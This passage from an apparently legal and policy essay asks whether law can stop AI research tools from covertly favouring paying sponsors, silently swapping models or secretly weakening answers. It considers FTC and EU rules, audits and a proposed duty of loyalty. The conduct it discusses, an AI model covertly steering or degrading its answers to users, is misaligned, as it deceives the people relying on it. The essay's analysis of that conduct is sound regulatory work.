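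A customer can seldom enforce these promises herself. Most appear in blog posts and policy documents, which providers can change at any time, as OpenAI did with the description of its shopping results. The contract is the terms of service, which typically disclaim any guarantee that answers are accurate. A university that buys thousands of licences has more bargaining power and could insist on a clause that forbids paid influence on answers, requires notice whenever another model replaces the one it pays for, and lets it cancel without penalty if the provider breaks either promise.

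### What the law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under its 1983 policy, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. That covers advertising disguised as neutral information, and the FTC has told search engines to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones. A chatbot that recommended a product because the product's maker had paid, without disclosing the payment, would probably break the same rule.

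The FTC can also treat a broken public promise as deception, even if the promise isn't in the contract. OpenAI has pledged to keep ads from influencing answers, so if it secretly sold that influence, the FTC could argue that OpenAI had deceived its customers. A company that never made such a promise could still be liable for hiding paid influence, but the FTC would have to show that users reasonably expected neutral advice.

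Customers who pay for one model and secretly get another have a strong complaint. The case is less certain when a provider serves the named model but silently weakens it on some topics, because the provider could reply that it never promised equal quality on every topic. Its terms or system card may mention the limit, which would make deception harder to prove, although a disclosure that ordinary customers are unlikely to see may not be enough.

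Only the FTC can sue under the FTC Act. Most states have similar laws that let customers sue, but customers usually have to show a loss. A researcher would have to prove that the provider slanted the answer and that she lost money as a result. She probably couldn't prove either without the provider's internal records. A court can order the provider to hand those over only after she has brought a plausible case.

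The European Union has more specific rules about hidden advertising. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids companies from using paid promotion in editorial content without making this clear. Since 2022 it has also forbidden them from giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. The later rule seems to cover a chatbot that searches for products in reply to a consumer's question.

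These rules protect consumers, however, whom EU law defines as people acting outside their trade, business or profession. A biologist who asks a chatbot which microscope her laboratory should buy is acting within her profession, so the directive may not protect her, although it would if she were buying a camera for herself. The E-Commerce Directive gives her some protection, because it requires online advertising to be identifiable as advertising and isn't limited to consumers. The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to label ads and name who paid for them, but whether a chatbot counts as a platform depends on how it works.

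EU law also covers changes to a digital service, again only for consumers. A company that changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed must have a valid reason stated in the contract and tell the customer clearly. A hidden limit added after someone had subscribed might break this rule. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban is therefore unlikely to cover a tool that manipulates a user into buying an overpriced statistics package.

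Companies that build on a model have duties too. Aaronson and Moreno cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada was liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer and could not avoid that liability by blaming the chatbot. By similar reasoning, a firm that sells a literature tool may be responsible for misleading its customers even if another company supplied the model. But the Air Canada case involved a clear factual error about the airline's own fares, and it would be much harder to sue over a subtly unbalanced literature summary.

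### Do audit laws cover this problem?

An audit could uncover problems that customers can't, but only if the auditor is required to look for them. Illinois's SB 315 is aimed at the safety of frontier AI. An auditor working under it, such as METR at Anthropic, might find a hidden limit on AI research but would have little reason to test for commercial bias.

The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report auditors' misconduct to the agency. These rules would help with conflicts of interest like those that critics saw in Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an embedded evaluator, but they would not require any company to test its model for commercial bias.

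To protect researchers, an audit law would have to cover ordinary commercial conduct. An auditor could examine the provider's system prompts, its contracts with advertisers, its rules for routing requests and the signals it rewards in training. She could publish whether any of them favoured the provider or its partners. To meet providers' objection that these are trade secrets, she could report that a prompt contained no instruction to favour a sponsor without publishing the prompt.

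### Should providers owe their users loyalty?

Doctors and lawyers have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a version of this duty for digital companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that people depend on these companies, reveal a great deal to them and can't monitor what they do, much like patients with their doctors. He concluded that the companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, although narrower ones than a doctor's.

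Balkin was writing about companies that collect personal data, but an AI research tool resembles a professional adviser more closely than a social network does, because it answers questions about the user's own problem in the manner of an expert. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes people trusting AI agents that appear supportive while pursuing goals that conflict with theirs. It lists covert advertising, political propaganda, nudging and surveillance among the resulting harms. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to deserve the trust that its product invites.

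A duty of loyalty would forbid a provider from steering a researcher towards its own cloud service when a rival's suited her better. It would also forbid the provider from secretly giving her worse help, because a loyal adviser who will not help says so. It need not forbid safety restrictions. A lawyer can refuse to help a client commit fraud without being disloyal, and a provider could likewise refuse to help with a dangerous experiment if it told the researcher it was refusing.

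Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main objection is that a company's directors already have a fiduciary duty to its shareholders. When users would benefit from less advertising and shareholders from more, the directors can't be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen add that a doctor's income doesn't normally depend on acting against her patients, whereas a company that sells targeted advertising is constantly tempted to act against its users. They also fear that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking them up or banning some business models.

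Balkin has replied that companies must obey the law even when breaking it would earn shareholders more, so a legal duty to users would take priority. This is a good answer when the duty is clear, but a weaker one when directors have to interpret a general word like "loyalty", because they will tend to choose the reading that costs shareholders least.

Khan and Pozen's objection applies somewhat differently to AI companies. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. This gives directors more freedom to put users first but doesn't oblige them to, because the stated purpose concerns humanity as a whole and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Concern for humanity can even conflict with a particular user's interests, as when a provider limits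 a researcher's work because it considers the field dangerous.

A provider that lives on subscriptions has fewer reasons to be disloyal than one that sells advertising, so a duty of loyalty would cost it less. OpenAI does both, and might lose little revenue by being loyal to a university with a paid licence but much more by being loyal to a student on the free plan.

Lawmakers could avoid much of the dispute over how far a duty of loyalty should reach by turning the clearest parts of that duty into specific rules. They could require a provider to tell users when another model has answered them, when a restriction has weakened an answer, and when anyone has paid to influence one. They would also have to extend these rules to people using the tools at work, whom much consumer law leaves out. A regulator with the power to inspect internal records could then enforce the rules without deciding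 what a perfectly loyal answer would have been.
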